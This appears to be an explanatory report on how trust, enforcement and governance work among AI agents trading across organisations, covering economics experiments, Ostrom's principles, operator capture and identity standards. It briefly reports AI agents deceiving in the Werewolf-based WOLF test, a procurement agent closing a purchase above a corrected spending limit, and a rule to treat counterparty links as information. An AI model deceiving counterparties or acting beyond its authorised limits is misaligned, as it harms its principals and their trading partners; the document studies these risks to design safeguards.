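| 0.1 | 237 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 185 | 85 |
| 0.9 | 133 | 137 |

With enforcement at 0.9, nobody gains by breaking a contract. At 0.1, cheating pays very well, but a first player who recognises a cheat offers no contract, because contracting would earn the first player 33 cents and not contracting earns 50. Honest players therefore get the contracts and earn 150 cents, while cheats earn 50. Honesty does worst at the middle level, where the first player earns more by contracting with a known cheat than by offering no contract. The first player then has no reason to avoid cheats, who earn 185 cents while honest players earn 150. If people or programs that earn more become more common, moderate enforcement drives out the honest ones.

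Bohnet and colleagues tested this with 154 students over nine rounds. The chance of enforcement differed between sessions for the first three rounds and was 0.1 for everyone after that. In the five sessions where partners changed every round, second players honoured 41% of contracts in round 4 and 77% in round 9. But trust remained limited, as first players offered only 34 of 69 possible contracts even in round 9.

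The result matches the prediction but gives less support to the proposed cause. Partners were anonymous, so honest second players could not attract more contracts than cheats, who still earned more per contract. Something other than individual earnings must have made the students more honest. After every round they learned how many contracts others had honoured, which may have influenced them.

### Which effects need human motives?

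The reaction that Kosfeld and Falk observed depends on how people feel about control. A program that only compares payoffs would not react this way and would simply do the required minimum. Language models might imitate the human reaction because they learn from human writing, but this needs to be tested separately.

The day-care result has two explanations, and only one depends on human feelings. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) describe the more familiar one, in which the fine turned extra care into something parents could buy and weakened their social motives for being punctual. In Gneezy and Rustichini's own explanation, parents concluded from the fine that the worst penalty was milder than they had feared. A seller's agent could draw the same conclusion if it had thought late delivery might lead to exclusion and the marketplace then published a small fine. The marketplace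 can avoid this by stating that repeated lateness also leads to suspension.

The argument about moderate enforcement also applies to programs. It assumes that some agents honour contracts even when cheating would earn them more, whatever their developers' reasons for building them that way. Users who switch to whichever agent earns the most would then select among them, as in the simulation by Tewolde and colleagues. The rules in that simulation made cooperation profitable and selection favoured it, but in a marketplace with a 50% chance of enforcement, selection could favour cheating.

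Weakening enforcement would not help such a marketplace if its members are strangers. Honest players do well under weak enforcement only if their partners can tell them from cheats at least sometimes. If agents can change names freely, buyers would mostly stay away, so the marketplace should aim for the high end of the table.

The strategies in Chen's game don't depend on human motives either. Holding back in the example with 1, 5 and 6 units is a best reply for any agent trying to survive. The rate of targeting did depend partly on the agents' stated goal, though. It fell from 87% to 68% under the named rule when Chen replaced the competitive goal with a cooperative one.

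Some direct evidence suggests that language models may not respond to incentives as people do. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents needed information from each other to complete tasks and could share it without any loss to themselves. A simulated payment of $1,000 for each truthful message more than doubled o3's performance and improved that of GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 by 50% to 80%. The payment evidently did not crowd out their willingness to help, although o3 may have had little to begin with.

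People's contributions to a shared pool decline over repeated rounds, but Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that those of Qwen 2.5 models stayed flat or rose. Teo concludes that these models do not revise their beliefs about other players during a game. Such agents might also fail to learn from a new fine what the parents in Haifa apparently learned.

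### Less trust in the partner, more in the deal

In *Trust and control*, Castelfranchi and Falcone answer the argument that control displaces trust. They agree that control works against trust in the narrow sense of reliance on the partner's own willingness and competence. But an agent that delegates a task needs enough trust in the whole arrangement, and control can increase that overall trust even as it lowers trust in the partner.

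In the filter purchase, the laboratory's three beliefs, 0.9 for the circumstances, 0.95 for the seller's ability and 0.9 for its willingness, multiplied to 0.77. Tracking the parcel raised the first to 0.99. If the seller resented the tracking and the laboratory therefore lowered its estimate of the seller's willingness to 0.85, the product would still rise to 0.80. Tracking would make things worse only if that estimate fell below about 0.82.

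Control can also make a partner more willing or more effective, which raises trust in the partner itself. Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish control that influences the partner to prevent a violation from control that limits the damage afterwards. A deposit that the seller can forfeit mainly influences the seller, so its benefit depends on how the seller reacts. A refund of 60 euros limits the damage. It lowers the laboratory's threshold to 0.5, so without the tracking, the purchase would be worthwhile as long as the seller's willingness stayed above about 0.58. Both kinds of control require the laboratory to trust whoever runs them.

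Recent evidence from experiments with people suggests that trust and enforcement can depend on each other. In *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) set up markets in which seven employers offered wages to ten workers over 15 periods, and workers chose their effort after accepting an offer. Beforehand, the researchers showed employers examples of either trustworthy or untrustworthy workers from earlier sessions.

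When employers could break their wage promises, these first impressions made no difference, and both wages and effort stayed low. When promises were binding, trusting employers paid more at first, but the effect faded. The effect was large and lasting only when employers could also track each worker's past performance. Trusting employers then offered high wages, learned which workers worked hard in return, and kept rewarding them. Distrustful employers offered low wages from the start, so they never learned which workers would have worked hard for higher wages.

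Better enforcement may achieve little if participants expect deals to go badly. A marketplace that improves enforcement could also show new members how often past deals went well, provided the record is accurate.

### Testing one rule at a time

Chen's method is useful well beyond this one game. Suppose a marketplace lets three suppliers fill a large order together and has to decide who pays the penalty if they deliver too little. It could test the clause before using it:

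1. Choose the models that are likely to take part, and fix their versions, instructions, resources and the information they receive.
2. Run the order many times under each version of the penalty clause, changing nothing else.
3. Record how often the order fails and which supplier bears the loss, separately for each way of dividing capacity among the suppliers.
4. Reject any clause that exceeds limits set in advance for failed orders or for losses that the others push onto one supplier.
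5. Repeat the test when a model, its instructions, the suppliers' resources or the clause changes.

The marketplace should also include a version with no penalty. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), cooperation in groups of agents without any institution ranged from 0% (Qwen) to 100% (Claude). A penalty could greatly increase cooperation among the Qwen agents, but it could only reduce cooperation among the Claude agents or leave it unchanged.

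The test has to last as long as the real dealings do. Chen's anonymous rule would have looked like a success after a single round. Longer tests are easier with software agents than with people, because a designer can restart the same agents without their memories and try the next rule. Gneezy and Rustichini could not reset the parents in their study after the fine.

Varying one rule at a time shows which change caused an effect, but it can miss rules that work only in combination. In Bartling and colleagues' markets, binding promises alone produced a temporary gain, and a designer who tested nothing further might have discarded them. Rules that look useful are therefore also worth testing in pairs.

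An open marketplace also does not control its members' agents and cannot keep them from changing. It can test the models it has access to, but the next supplier may bring one that behaves as differently from the others as Gemini 3 Pro did. Chen recommends continued monitoring after a rule takes effect, with an alert if losses keep falling on the same kind of agent. The marketplace could also apply a new clause to a random half of its orders and compare them with the other half, as Gneezy and Rustichini did with day-care centres.

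## Why should agents trust the institution itself?

A marketplace that can apply a new clause to a random half of its orders can also apply it only to the suppliers it dislikes. An institution lets the laboratory buy from a seller it knows nothing about, but the laboratory must instead trust whoever writes, runs and changes the rules. If a regulator supervises the marketplace, the laboratory must trust the regulator, who also needs a supervisor, and this regress could continue without end.

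The filter purchase shows how much depends on the operator. A refund of 60 euros lowered the laboratory's threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, on the assumption that the marketplace always pays. If it pays with probability r, a cheating seller costs the laboratory 80 − 60r on average, and the threshold becomes

p > (80 − 60r) / (100 − 60r).

If the marketplace honours the refund half the time (r = 0.5), the threshold is 0.71. The refund then lowers the threshold by less than a third as much as the laboratory was promised.

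An operator can fail its members in several ways. The company behind the marketplace may sell filters itself and decide disputes in its own favour. It may suspend small sellers for late delivery but overlook late delivery by a seller that pays a third of the marketplace's fees. Sellers may gradually fill the committee that sets their own deposits, which is known as capture. The operator may change the definition of "delivered" from "arrived" to "dispatched" overnight, after the laboratory's agent has read the rules. It may also take a bribe to hide an unpaid judgment, like the corrupt judge in Milgrom and colleagues' paper.

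The laboratory could catch the changed definition by comparing two versions of the rules. Selective enforcement is harder to catch, because each decision can look reasonable until someone compares it with how the marketplace treated other sellers.

### Members who run their own institution

One way to stop the regress is to let the people who depend on the rules manage them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share a common-pool resource, such as irrigation water, which runs out if everyone takes too much. She found communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States that had prevented overuse with their own rules, although game theory predicted that self-interested users would ruin a shared resource unless a government took control of it or private owners divided it up. She drew eight principles from the arrangements that lasted.

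Ostrom also distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern daily use, such as how much water each farmer may take. Collective-choice rules govern how members change the operational rules, and constitutional rules determine who may help set the collective-choice rules. The higher levels are harder to change, so members know what to expect while they argue about the lower ones.

Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012), in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, turned six of the principles into rules that software agents can apply:

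| Ostrom's principle | Version for software agents |
|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | A gatekeeper admits and excludes members |
| 2. Rules that suit local conditions | A head allocates the resource by queue or by equal ration |
| 3. Users help to choose and change the rules | Members vote on the method of allocation |
| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | A member acts as monitor and checks a sample of the others |
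| 5. Graduated sanctions | An offender loses access for 5, then 10, then 15 rounds, and then its membership |
| 6. Quick and cheap ways to resolve conflicts | An offender can appeal to the head |
| 7. Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | Not tested, since the simulation has no outside authority |
| 8. Smaller institutions sit inside larger ones | Left for later work |

Pitt and colleagues write these rules in the Event Calculus, a logic for stating which events begin or end a fact. Like Jones and Sergot, they separate the power to do something from permission to do it. In plain words, their rules for expelling a member by jury look like this:

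```
Expulsion ends A's membership     IF  the gatekeeper has the power to expel A
The gatekeeper has the power      IF  the members have voted to expel A
The gatekeeper has permission     IF  A's sanctions have reached the limit
```

A designer can also leave out the vote, which gives the gatekeeper the power to expel anyone at any time. Expelling an innocent member would then break the rules but still take effect. A jury protects members better because expulsion without a vote is void.

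### Adding the principles one at a time

The simulation had 120 agents, 100 of them members, and ran for up to 500 rounds. They shared a stock of at most 10,000 units, which was refilled at a rate that changed every 50 rounds. Members together requested about 4,500 units a round, but in lean periods at most 3,500 were added. Half of the outsiders took units without permission.

In some versions, half of the members also took up to 20% more than their share, and one member in twenty took the wrong amount by mistake. Pitt and colleagues ran each version 100 times and added up what the agents obtained, in thousands of units. The maximum possible total was about 2,002.

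| Principles in force | All members obey | Half take too much, and some make mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 597 | not run |
| 1 and 2 | 780 | not run |
| 1 to 3 | 1,993 | 765 |
| 1 to 4 | 405 with frequent checks, 1,829 with rare ones | 1,000 |
| 1 to 5 | not run | 1,537 |
| 1 to 6 | not run | 1,581 |

When all members obeyed, the first three principles were enough to keep every run going to the end. When half of them took too much, four runs in five exhausted the stock before round 140. Monitoring saved most of these runs, but the institution expelled members at the first offence, so it lost many that had only made a mistake. Graduated sanctions gave offenders a chance to improve, and no run exhausted its stock. Appeals kept even more members in the institution, although a few runs then failed early because some deliberate offenders won their appeals.

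Monitoring can also ruin an honest community. Each check used 50 units, so checking ten of the 100 members used 500 units a round, as much as ten members would have asked for. When checks were frequent, the stock ran out before round 150 in every run, even though all the members obeyed the rules. Pitt and colleagues call the six principles necessary and sufficient for an institution to last, but their results show that the fourth, monitoring, can do harm when nobody is cheating.

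It is also unclear whether voting itself caused the large gain. Members voted on the allocation method every round. In the versions without voting, an outside party chose the method by the same reasoning but reviewed it only every 50 rounds. The members may therefore have done better because they reacted faster, and an outside party who reviewed the method every round might have done just as well.

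The officials in this simulation are honest by design. The monitor never files a false report. The head imposes sanctions and also decides appeals against them, and nobody can replace the head. The experiment therefore shows how self-governance handles bad members, but it doesn't test what happens under a bad head.

### Finding out whether anyone enforces the rules

An agent new to a marketplace can read that it punishes fraud, but fraud may be rare, and the agent could trade for months before seeing how the marketplace responds to a case. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) argues that unimportant rules can provide the missing evidence. The paper calls a rule "silly" if breaking it harms nobody directly, as with a dress code. One example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, who mock a man for making overlong arrows with brightly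 coloured feathers.

In their model, group members repeatedly meet in pairs, one as a potential victim and the other as a bystander. A third party breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the third party obeys and loses 1 when it does not. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses, but both members still learn whether the bystander punishes. Anyone can leave the group for good and receive 0, so staying is better than leaving only if more than half of the others are punishers.

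Suppose a member has only vague beliefs, equivalent to having seen 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. Its estimate of the share of punishers is 1.2/2 = 0.6. If the next bystander is not a punisher, the estimate drops to 1.2/3 = 0.4, and the member may leave a group that was worth staying in. If it first sees ten bystanders in cases that mostly involve silly rules, and six of them are punishers, the estimate is still 7.2/12 = 0.6 but rests on much more evidence. Because the silly rules are added to the important ones, the member learns faster without taking more risks.

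Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 that had just lost confidence in their enforcement although 60% of members were still punishers. When nine in ten interactions involved silly rules and enforcing them placed little burden on members, about three-quarters of the groups survived, with an average of 50 members. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members. When the true share of punishers was only 40%, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which was better for their members.

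The rules must put little burden on punishers, though. If a punisher loses 0.02 per interaction, one in a group with nine silly interactions for every important one loses 0.2 per important interaction. That equals a victim's average gain from an important interaction when 60% of bystanders punish (0.6 − 0.4), and such groups collapsed quickly.

A buying agent could use the same idea by watching whether a marketplace removes listings that lack a required photograph. In the model, a bystander punishes either every violation or none, so its response to a silly rule shows how it would respond to an important one. A real marketplace, however, might delete every incomplete listing automatically and still protect its largest seller from fraud complaints. The enforcement of small rules is therefore better evidence about neglect than about favouritism, and it is most informative when the same people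 handle small and serious cases.

Silly rules may also help agents learn to enforce rules. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained populations of 12 agents by trial and error to collect berries of 24 colours. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one colour was poisonous and, 100 steps after an agent ate it, reduced the value of each further berry to 1. In one version, an agent that ate the poisonous berry looked different to the others until one of them punished it. The offender lost 35 points and the punisher earned 15. Another version added a silly rule that also forbade a harmless berry.

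Without any taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with both a useful taboo and a pointless one avoided it better than agents with only the useful taboo, and they punished fewer innocent agents. Their total reward was higher only in the middle stages of training, partly because punishment reduces reward. The environment marked the offenders, so these agents never had to find out what the rules were or whether an authority applied them fairly.

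### Learning whose rulings count

A newcomer may also find several authorities that each claim to make the rules. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) placed a GPT-4 agent in a simulated village where one or more chieftains announced which fruit to harvest. The villagers followed fixed scripts and criticised anyone who harvested the wrong one. The agent used an added component to predict whether the villagers, and each chieftain, would criticise each possible action. It then gave more weight to chieftains whose rulings matched the villagers' criticism.

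When the villagers all followed one of several chieftains, the agent with this component harvested the right fruit at least 90% of the time, while an agent without it often failed to. When the villagers ignored the only chieftain, the agent still obeyed him if it had one neighbour, but almost never did if it had five. Each test ran only three times.

An agent that learns this way finds out whom the others obey. If every villager followed a corrupt chieftain, the agent would learn to follow him too. Following him helps the agent avoid criticism, but it does not show whether he deserves the agent's trust.

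Later work suggests that agents also have trouble telling enforced rules from mere habits. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer discussed exam questions with two other agents, who refused to share their reasoning if it broke an unstated rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Newcomers that could look back at only the last ten debates rarely worked out the rule, even when they used a frontier model.

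Adding components for learning norms helped considerably, but it introduced another error, which was to mistake harmless habits for rules. In one test, the real rule was to include a certain symbol, but the other agents also habitually used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". One component classified all four as compulsory. Newcomers continued to copy such habits even when the researchers penalised them for it.

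The newcomer in these tests was a small model, Gemma-3 4B, although its added component could use a stronger one. An agent that makes the same mistake in a marketplace might buy insurance on every order because the other buyers do. It would also misread the signal that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe, since a custom that everyone happens to follow is not evidence of enforcement. The marketplace can spare agents this guesswork by publishing its rules and a record of how it has applied them.

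### Dividing and checking the operator's power

Published rules help protect agents against silent changes if each deal refers to a fixed version. The marketplace can compute a digital fingerprint of the rules, a short code that changes whenever the text does, and include that code in every contract. If "delivered" meant "arrived" when the laboratory paid, a later change to the definition does not apply to that order.

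A tamper-evident log protects the record of decisions in a similar way. Each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so altering an old decision changes every later fingerprint. Anyone who has kept a recent fingerprint can prove the alteration. However, the log cannot show a complaint that the operator never entered. The laboratory needs a signed receipt when it complains so it can later prove that the entry is missing.

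Even an accurate record does little good if the same people write the rules, carry them out and judge complaints. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes splitting these tasks among three branches. The first sets the rules and writes them into programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single participant controls. The second does the work inside protected hardware that can prove which program it ran. The third checks the result before anyone can release it or take an irreversible step, and refers disputes to a separate judicial body.

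For the filter purchase, this would mean that one group sets the refund rule, another processes the payment, and a third decides whether the seller cheated. Dividing the work this way would be slower. The fish market lowers its price after 200 milliseconds of silence, so a separate check on every bid could hold up the auction. A check after the sale, but before the money leaves the house, would fit better.

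Ruan illustrates the design with a detailed hypothetical example of an international financial settlement. Ruan's own foundation is behind the system and its digital token, so outside testing would be especially valuable. The formal separation of the three branches could also fail if one company controlled them all through its votes. Ruan acknowledges that more theoretical work is needed to establish when all participants would have reason to accept the judicial body's decisions.

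*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) asks which institutions a whole society of agents needs. It draws on the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these functions into the same four, which gives 16 kinds of institution, and then divides once more to get 64 functions. In OpenClaw, a large network of independently run agents, Ruan found evidence of at most 19% of these 64 functions.

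This figure measures how much of Parsons's list the network covers, not how far its members can trust it. A marketplace could have a court, a legislature and a school for new agents and still favour its largest seller. Ruan describes the architecture as a design specification, not a prediction of how agents will behave, and notes that deceptive agents will try to get around institutions. The list is most useful for spotting a missing institution, such as a court.

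An appeal needs a judge who did not make the original decision, and the head in Pitt and colleagues' simulation could not offer one. An outside auditor can look for patterns that no single appeal would reveal. It could open ordinary accounts, deliberately ship some orders late and record the penalties. But it cannot pose as the marketplace's largest seller, so it also needs access to that seller's cases. If the marketplace chooses and pays the auditor, agents need a reason to trust the auditor too. Letting buyers and sellers each appoint one auditor would reduce this problem, because the two groups have opposite reasons to be lenient.

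Finally, members can threaten to leave, but this works best for those who least need protection. If a seller that pays a third of the fees threatens to move to a rival, the marketplace has a strong reason to give in, so the freedom to leave can cause favouritism. The laboratory buys filters only once in five years, so its departure would put little pressure on the marketplace. Small members can use the threat only if they act together, a rival exists, and they can take their deposits and trading records with them.

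Researchers have tested some of these remedies, but with operators that followed the rules:

| Remedy | Nearest evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' public rules, backed by fines, reduced collusion | An operator that changes the rules quietly |
| Tamper-evident log | The same experiment kept one | An operator that leaves cases out |
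| Separated powers | Ruan's design and worked example | The whole arrangement in use |
| Appeal | Pitt and colleagues' simulation | A judge independent of the head |
| Outside audit | Argument only | Whether it detects favouritism |
| Leaving | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulation, where members quit for a safe payoff | Moving to a rival institution |

### One authority or several

A single authority for all agents would mean one set of rules and one organisation to blame when something went wrong. It could ban a fraudulent seller everywhere within seconds. But if a group of sellers captured it, every buyer would suffer, and no one would have another authority to turn to.

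Suppose each authority has a 10% chance of being captured in a given year. With one authority, there is a 10% chance that all trade comes under captured rules. With five equal and independent authorities, the chance that all five are captured is 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one is captured rises to 41%. On average, a tenth of trade is affected either way. Having several authorities therefore lowers the average harm only if agents can tell which one has been captured and move elsewhere. Having several would help much less if all five relied on the same company to keep their logs.

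Evidence from human institutions does not generally favour central control. In her 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom reports that large studies of irrigation systems in Nepal and forests around the world challenge the presumption that governments always manage resources better than users do. But farmers who share a canal can see one another's fields and expect to remain neighbours. Agents that meet only once have neither advantage, so these findings apply best to stable groups of organisations that deal with each other often.

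Overlapping authorities can also contradict each other. One tribunal might order the filter seller to refund the laboratory while another, which the seller prefers, finds that the seller owes nothing. If sellers alone choose the tribunal, tribunals have a reason to rule leniently to win their business. The parties can avoid this by naming one tribunal in the contract before they know who will complain.

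A mixed arrangement seems best for most marketplaces. Each could set its own deposits and delivery rules, while a common body kept the register of identities and heard final appeals. This resembles Ostrom's eighth principle, which Pitt and colleagues left for later. The common body should have few powers, because capturing it would affect everyone.

### Agents vote, principals pay

Farmers who vote on water rules are subject to those rules themselves, but a software agent that votes for a bad rule loses nothing, and its principal bears the loss. Pitt and colleagues' simulation does not address this problem, because its agents have no principals and vote only on their own access to the resource.

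Suppose a marketplace proposes to stop inspecting parcels. Each month, this would save 90 small buyers 2 euros each and cost 10 buyers of expensive equipment 50 euros each. The agents vote 90 to 10 in favour, and their principals together lose 320 euros a month. Weighting votes by the amount at stake would reverse the result, but it would also let a few large companies write the rules for everyone else.

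Counting one vote per agent also lets a company gain votes by running a hundred copies of its agent. The marketplace should give each principal one vote instead, which again requires it to know who the principals are. Even then, if sixty companies use the same model for their agents, an update to that model could shift sixty votes at once without any company changing its mind.

Ostrom's levels suggest how to divide decisions between agents and their principals. Agents could vote on operational rules that the marketplace can easily reverse, such as whether to allocate scarce delivery slots by queue or by ration. Principals would have to approve changes to refunds, voting rights or the choice of judges, and those who object would need enough notice to finish their open deals and leave. Asking a person to approve every small change would lose most of the speed that agents offer, and people who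 receive fifty requests a day would probably stop reading them.

Some of those who bear the losses have no agent in the marketplace. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, a summary of Ostrom's work, gives as its third principle that most of the individuals affected by the rules belong to the group that can modify them. If two firms' agents vote to relax a ban on dividing the market, their customers pay the higher price. A marketplace could give a consumer body a seat or a veto on such rules, since a vote among the marketplace's members would not represent those customers.

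## What do agents of different organisations rely on in 2026?

Agents of different organisations are only beginning to deal with one another directly. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups for an August 2026 report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They found that companies mostly run agents internally, where staff can check the output, or give customer-facing agents narrow jobs under strict limits. When an agent does negotiate with another company, the other negotiator is often still a person, as when Pactum's agents bargain with Walmart's suppliers.

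Companies and standards bodies are gradually building institutions for dealings between agents of different organisations. They have made more progress on proving who sent an agent than on making someone pay when it causes a loss.

### Three settings and what trust rests on in each

Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

| Setting | Who governs the agents | What trust rests on | Example |
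|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs them all | Provenance: the organisation knows where every agent came from | A company's help-desk agent passes a travel request to its booking agent |
| Federated governance | Each organisation governs its own agents under shared rules | Mediation: a common framework binds both sides | Buyers' and sellers' agents trade in one marketplace |
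| Open environment | Nobody governs the whole | Verification of particular claims, or no trust at all | An agent meets an unknown agent on the public internet |

The fish market and the marketplace where the laboratory buys its filters are both federated settings. But a deployment can move to a weaker setting without anyone deciding it should. For example, a company that built a service agent for human customers has an outside agent in its system as soon as one customer uses a program to contact it.

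An agent can also leave a marketplace in the middle of a deal. If the seller's agent suggests continuing on another messaging service and the laboratory's agent follows the link, the marketplace can no longer check or record what they agree. Reid and colleagues recommend letting an agent connect only to services on an approved list, and treating any link from a counterparty as information rather than an instruction.

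In an open environment, they advise assuming that any counterparty may be hostile, because an agent that plans to cheat can cooperate at first. They cite WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, in which the agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. Werewolf requires some players to lie, so this figure doesn't show how common fraud would be in trade, but it does suggest that language models are poor at recognising a liar from conversation alone.

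An organisation that still wants to operate in the open can limit what its agent can do, so that a bad counterparty causes little damage, or it can join others in adopting voluntary standards for identity, discovery and reputation. Reid and colleagues call this second approach polycentric governance, because several independent authorities operate side by side. The laboratory could combine the two by letting its agent read catalogues anywhere but pay only through a marketplace it knows.

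### One unauthorised purchase, two layers of protection

A federated framework combines an agreement that binds the organisations with an infrastructure that carries and checks their agents' messages. Reid and colleagues describe a failure that involves both. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. The negotiation takes several days, and partway through, someone notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's own system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the corrected limit.

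Suppose the price is $15,000. The seller's agent has done nothing wrong, and the seller may already be packing the servers. The buyer can't reverse the order on its own, because the seller now holds a commitment and is acting on it. The two layers can help at different moments:

| | Agreement between the organisations | Infrastructure between the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | Defines what counts as placing an order | Makes both agents confirm the terms before either is committed |
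| Just after it | Gives each side a day to cancel | Holds the order until the day is over |
| In a dispute | Names an arbitrator and the evidence that counts | Keeps a log in which each side has signed its own entries |

The agreement and the infrastructure are each of little use alone. With only an agreement, the buyer can contest the purchase, but only slowly, through lawyers, and after the servers have shipped. The infrastructure lets software pause the order, but the companies still need to agree on who may cancel it and who pays for the delay.

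Allowing a day for cancellation also means that the seller has to keep the servers in reserve, and the buyer could use the time to look for a lower price. A cancellation fee could discourage this, and would also give the buyer a reason to keep its limits up to date.

A company that signs a log entry commits itself to the entry's accuracy, but the signature does not prove that the event took place. If two companies sign conflicting accounts of the same delivery, the arbitrator can at least see exactly where they disagree.

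The easiest repair is to check the limit again at the moment of purchase. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that does this. The protocol looks up the agent's current powers in the same record that governs the company's human staff, and reserves the amount against both a per-purchase limit and a total limit. It issues a single-use credential only after both steps. In the example, the protocol would have found the corrected limit of $10,000 and refused the order.

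Reserving the amount also keeps two of the company's agents from spending the same money, a risk the fish market faced when it ran several auctions at once.

### Who does the agent act for?

The seller in this example needs to know that the agent really represents the company. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose three digital tokens for this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. The tokens build on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give one online service access to their account at another, and on OpenID Connect, which adds proof of who the user is.

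For the filter purchase, the steps would be:

1. A member of the laboratory's staff logs in with an identity provider, which issues a user ID token.
2. The staff member registers the buying agent with the provider. An agent ID token then identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
3. The staff member signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two tokens and sets out what the agent may do and until when.
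4. The seller checks with the provider that all three are genuine and belong together before it deals with the agent.

A description of an agent's limits can prevent honest mistakes. South and colleagues give the example of a physician whose agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, so it misses a specialist's video assessment, and the physician overlooks the standard caveat at the end of the agent's recommendation. If the portal had received a description of this limit, it could have prompted a person to watch the video.

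Many agents today log in as their users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), an OpenID Foundation white paper, calls this impersonation and recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent. With such a token, a seller who receives a wrong order can tell whether a person or a program placed it.

The white paper finds that existing tools work well within one organisation but leave gaps between organisations, which do not share an identity provider or control each other's systems. A widely trusted issuer would help, but no equivalent of Let's Encrypt exists for agents. Reid and colleagues compare the situation to the early web, before Let's Encrypt made secure connections nearly universal by automatically issuing free certificates to websites.

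South and colleagues also point out that an identity provider can track which services an agent visits, because it handles every login. If a laboratory's agent used the provider to log in to suppliers, the provider could learn a good deal about the laboratory's unpublished research.

Proof of authority can also weaken an agent's bargaining position. If the delegation token shows the seller that the buying agent may spend 500 euros, the seller has little reason to accept 80. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods for proving claims without disclosing the details, for example proving that an account holds sufficient funds without disclosing the balance. The buying agent could similarly prove that it is authorised to place the order without revealing its spending limit.

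### When agents hire other agents

Suppose the laboratory's agent, which is allowed to spend up to 500 euros, hires a sourcing agent from another company, and the sourcing agent hires a third agent to place the order. The seller sees only the third agent. To rely on it, the seller needs proof of each delegation back to the laboratory.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the login standard, requires that no agent pass on more power than it holds. If the laboratory's agent lets the sourcing agent spend 200 euros, the sourcing agent can let the third agent spend at most 200. This rule alone does not limit the total, because the sourcing agent could let four buyers spend 200 euros each, or 800 together, without any credential exceeding the limit. Someone has to keep a running total, as in *Provable Authority*.

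South's white paper compares two ways to narrow an agent's powers. In the first, the agent asks a central server for a token with fewer powers each time it delegates. The server can enforce one policy and cancel tokens easily, but every request takes time. In the second, the agent creates the weaker token itself, without contacting anyone. This suits fast-moving networks, but the laboratory has no clear way to withdraw powers that other agents have passed on.

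The white paper therefore recommends limiting how many times a credential can be used. A credential that allows three purchases of up to 50 euros can cost the laboratory at most 150 euros, even if a cancellation never arrives. An expiry time gives weaker protection, because a program can make many purchases in an hour.

An agent may also receive its powers from more than one source. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that cancels a single link between two agents instead of all of an agent's access. If two departments of the laboratory use the same sourcing agent and one ends the arrangement, the agent can still work for the other.

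It is less clear how much of this works in practice. *AI Identity* (April 2026) found that no protocol could prove which person had authorised an action after three or four steps of delegation, and that the proposed solutions were not yet in production. The November access-control survey lists more mechanisms, but a seller that receives an order through a long chain of delegation should still ask for a deposit or deal with the first agent directly.

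The tokens' usefulness depends on the instructions behind them. South and colleagues argue that a plain-language instruction is too ambiguous to serve as a security limit. They propose having a language model translate it into exact permissions for the user to check. For example, "Buy what we need for the pump" could become "up to 100 euros, filters only, from these four marketplaces". The user may miss a mistake in the translation, particularly in a long list of permissions.

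### Registries and portable reputation

The laboratory's agent has to find a seller before it can check the seller's credentials. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for messages between agents from different vendors, lets each agent publish an "agent card" that lists its abilities and how to contact it. A registry can collect these cards.

A forged card could direct payments or confidential data to someone else, so the latest version of A2A supports signed cards. AG2's *Card Signing* explains that the signature ties the card to a key the reader already trusts and remains valid when the card passes through a registry. But a fraudulent seller can also sign its own card, and *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (Lin, 2026) adds that a card does not settle whether to grant an agent access.

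South's white paper describes the difficulty of first contact. A registry may lead an agent to a service its user has never heard of, so the user can't have approved it beforehand. The agent can pause and ask the user for approval on a phone or another trusted device, but the user may know nothing about the service either.

Registries of tools for agents raise the same problem. Reid and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which studied servers that offer such tools and found that the share with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. AI authorship doesn't make a tool unsafe, but it lets registries grow faster than people can review them.

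A user could learn more from a reputation service, especially if an agent's record followed it from one marketplace to another. MIT's Project NANDA is building a registry that would record an agent's accuracy, punctuality and incidents across many operators. ERC-8004, a standard that Ethereum developers proposed in 2025, uses public registries on a blockchain to record agents' identities, feedback about the agents and the results of independent checks.

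Portable records do not solve the problem that new identities are easy to create, and they give a cheat more to gain from inventing customers. An owner with a hundred accounts can use 99 of them to post good reviews of the other one. A registry that ties every account to a verified principal can count those 99 reviews as one.

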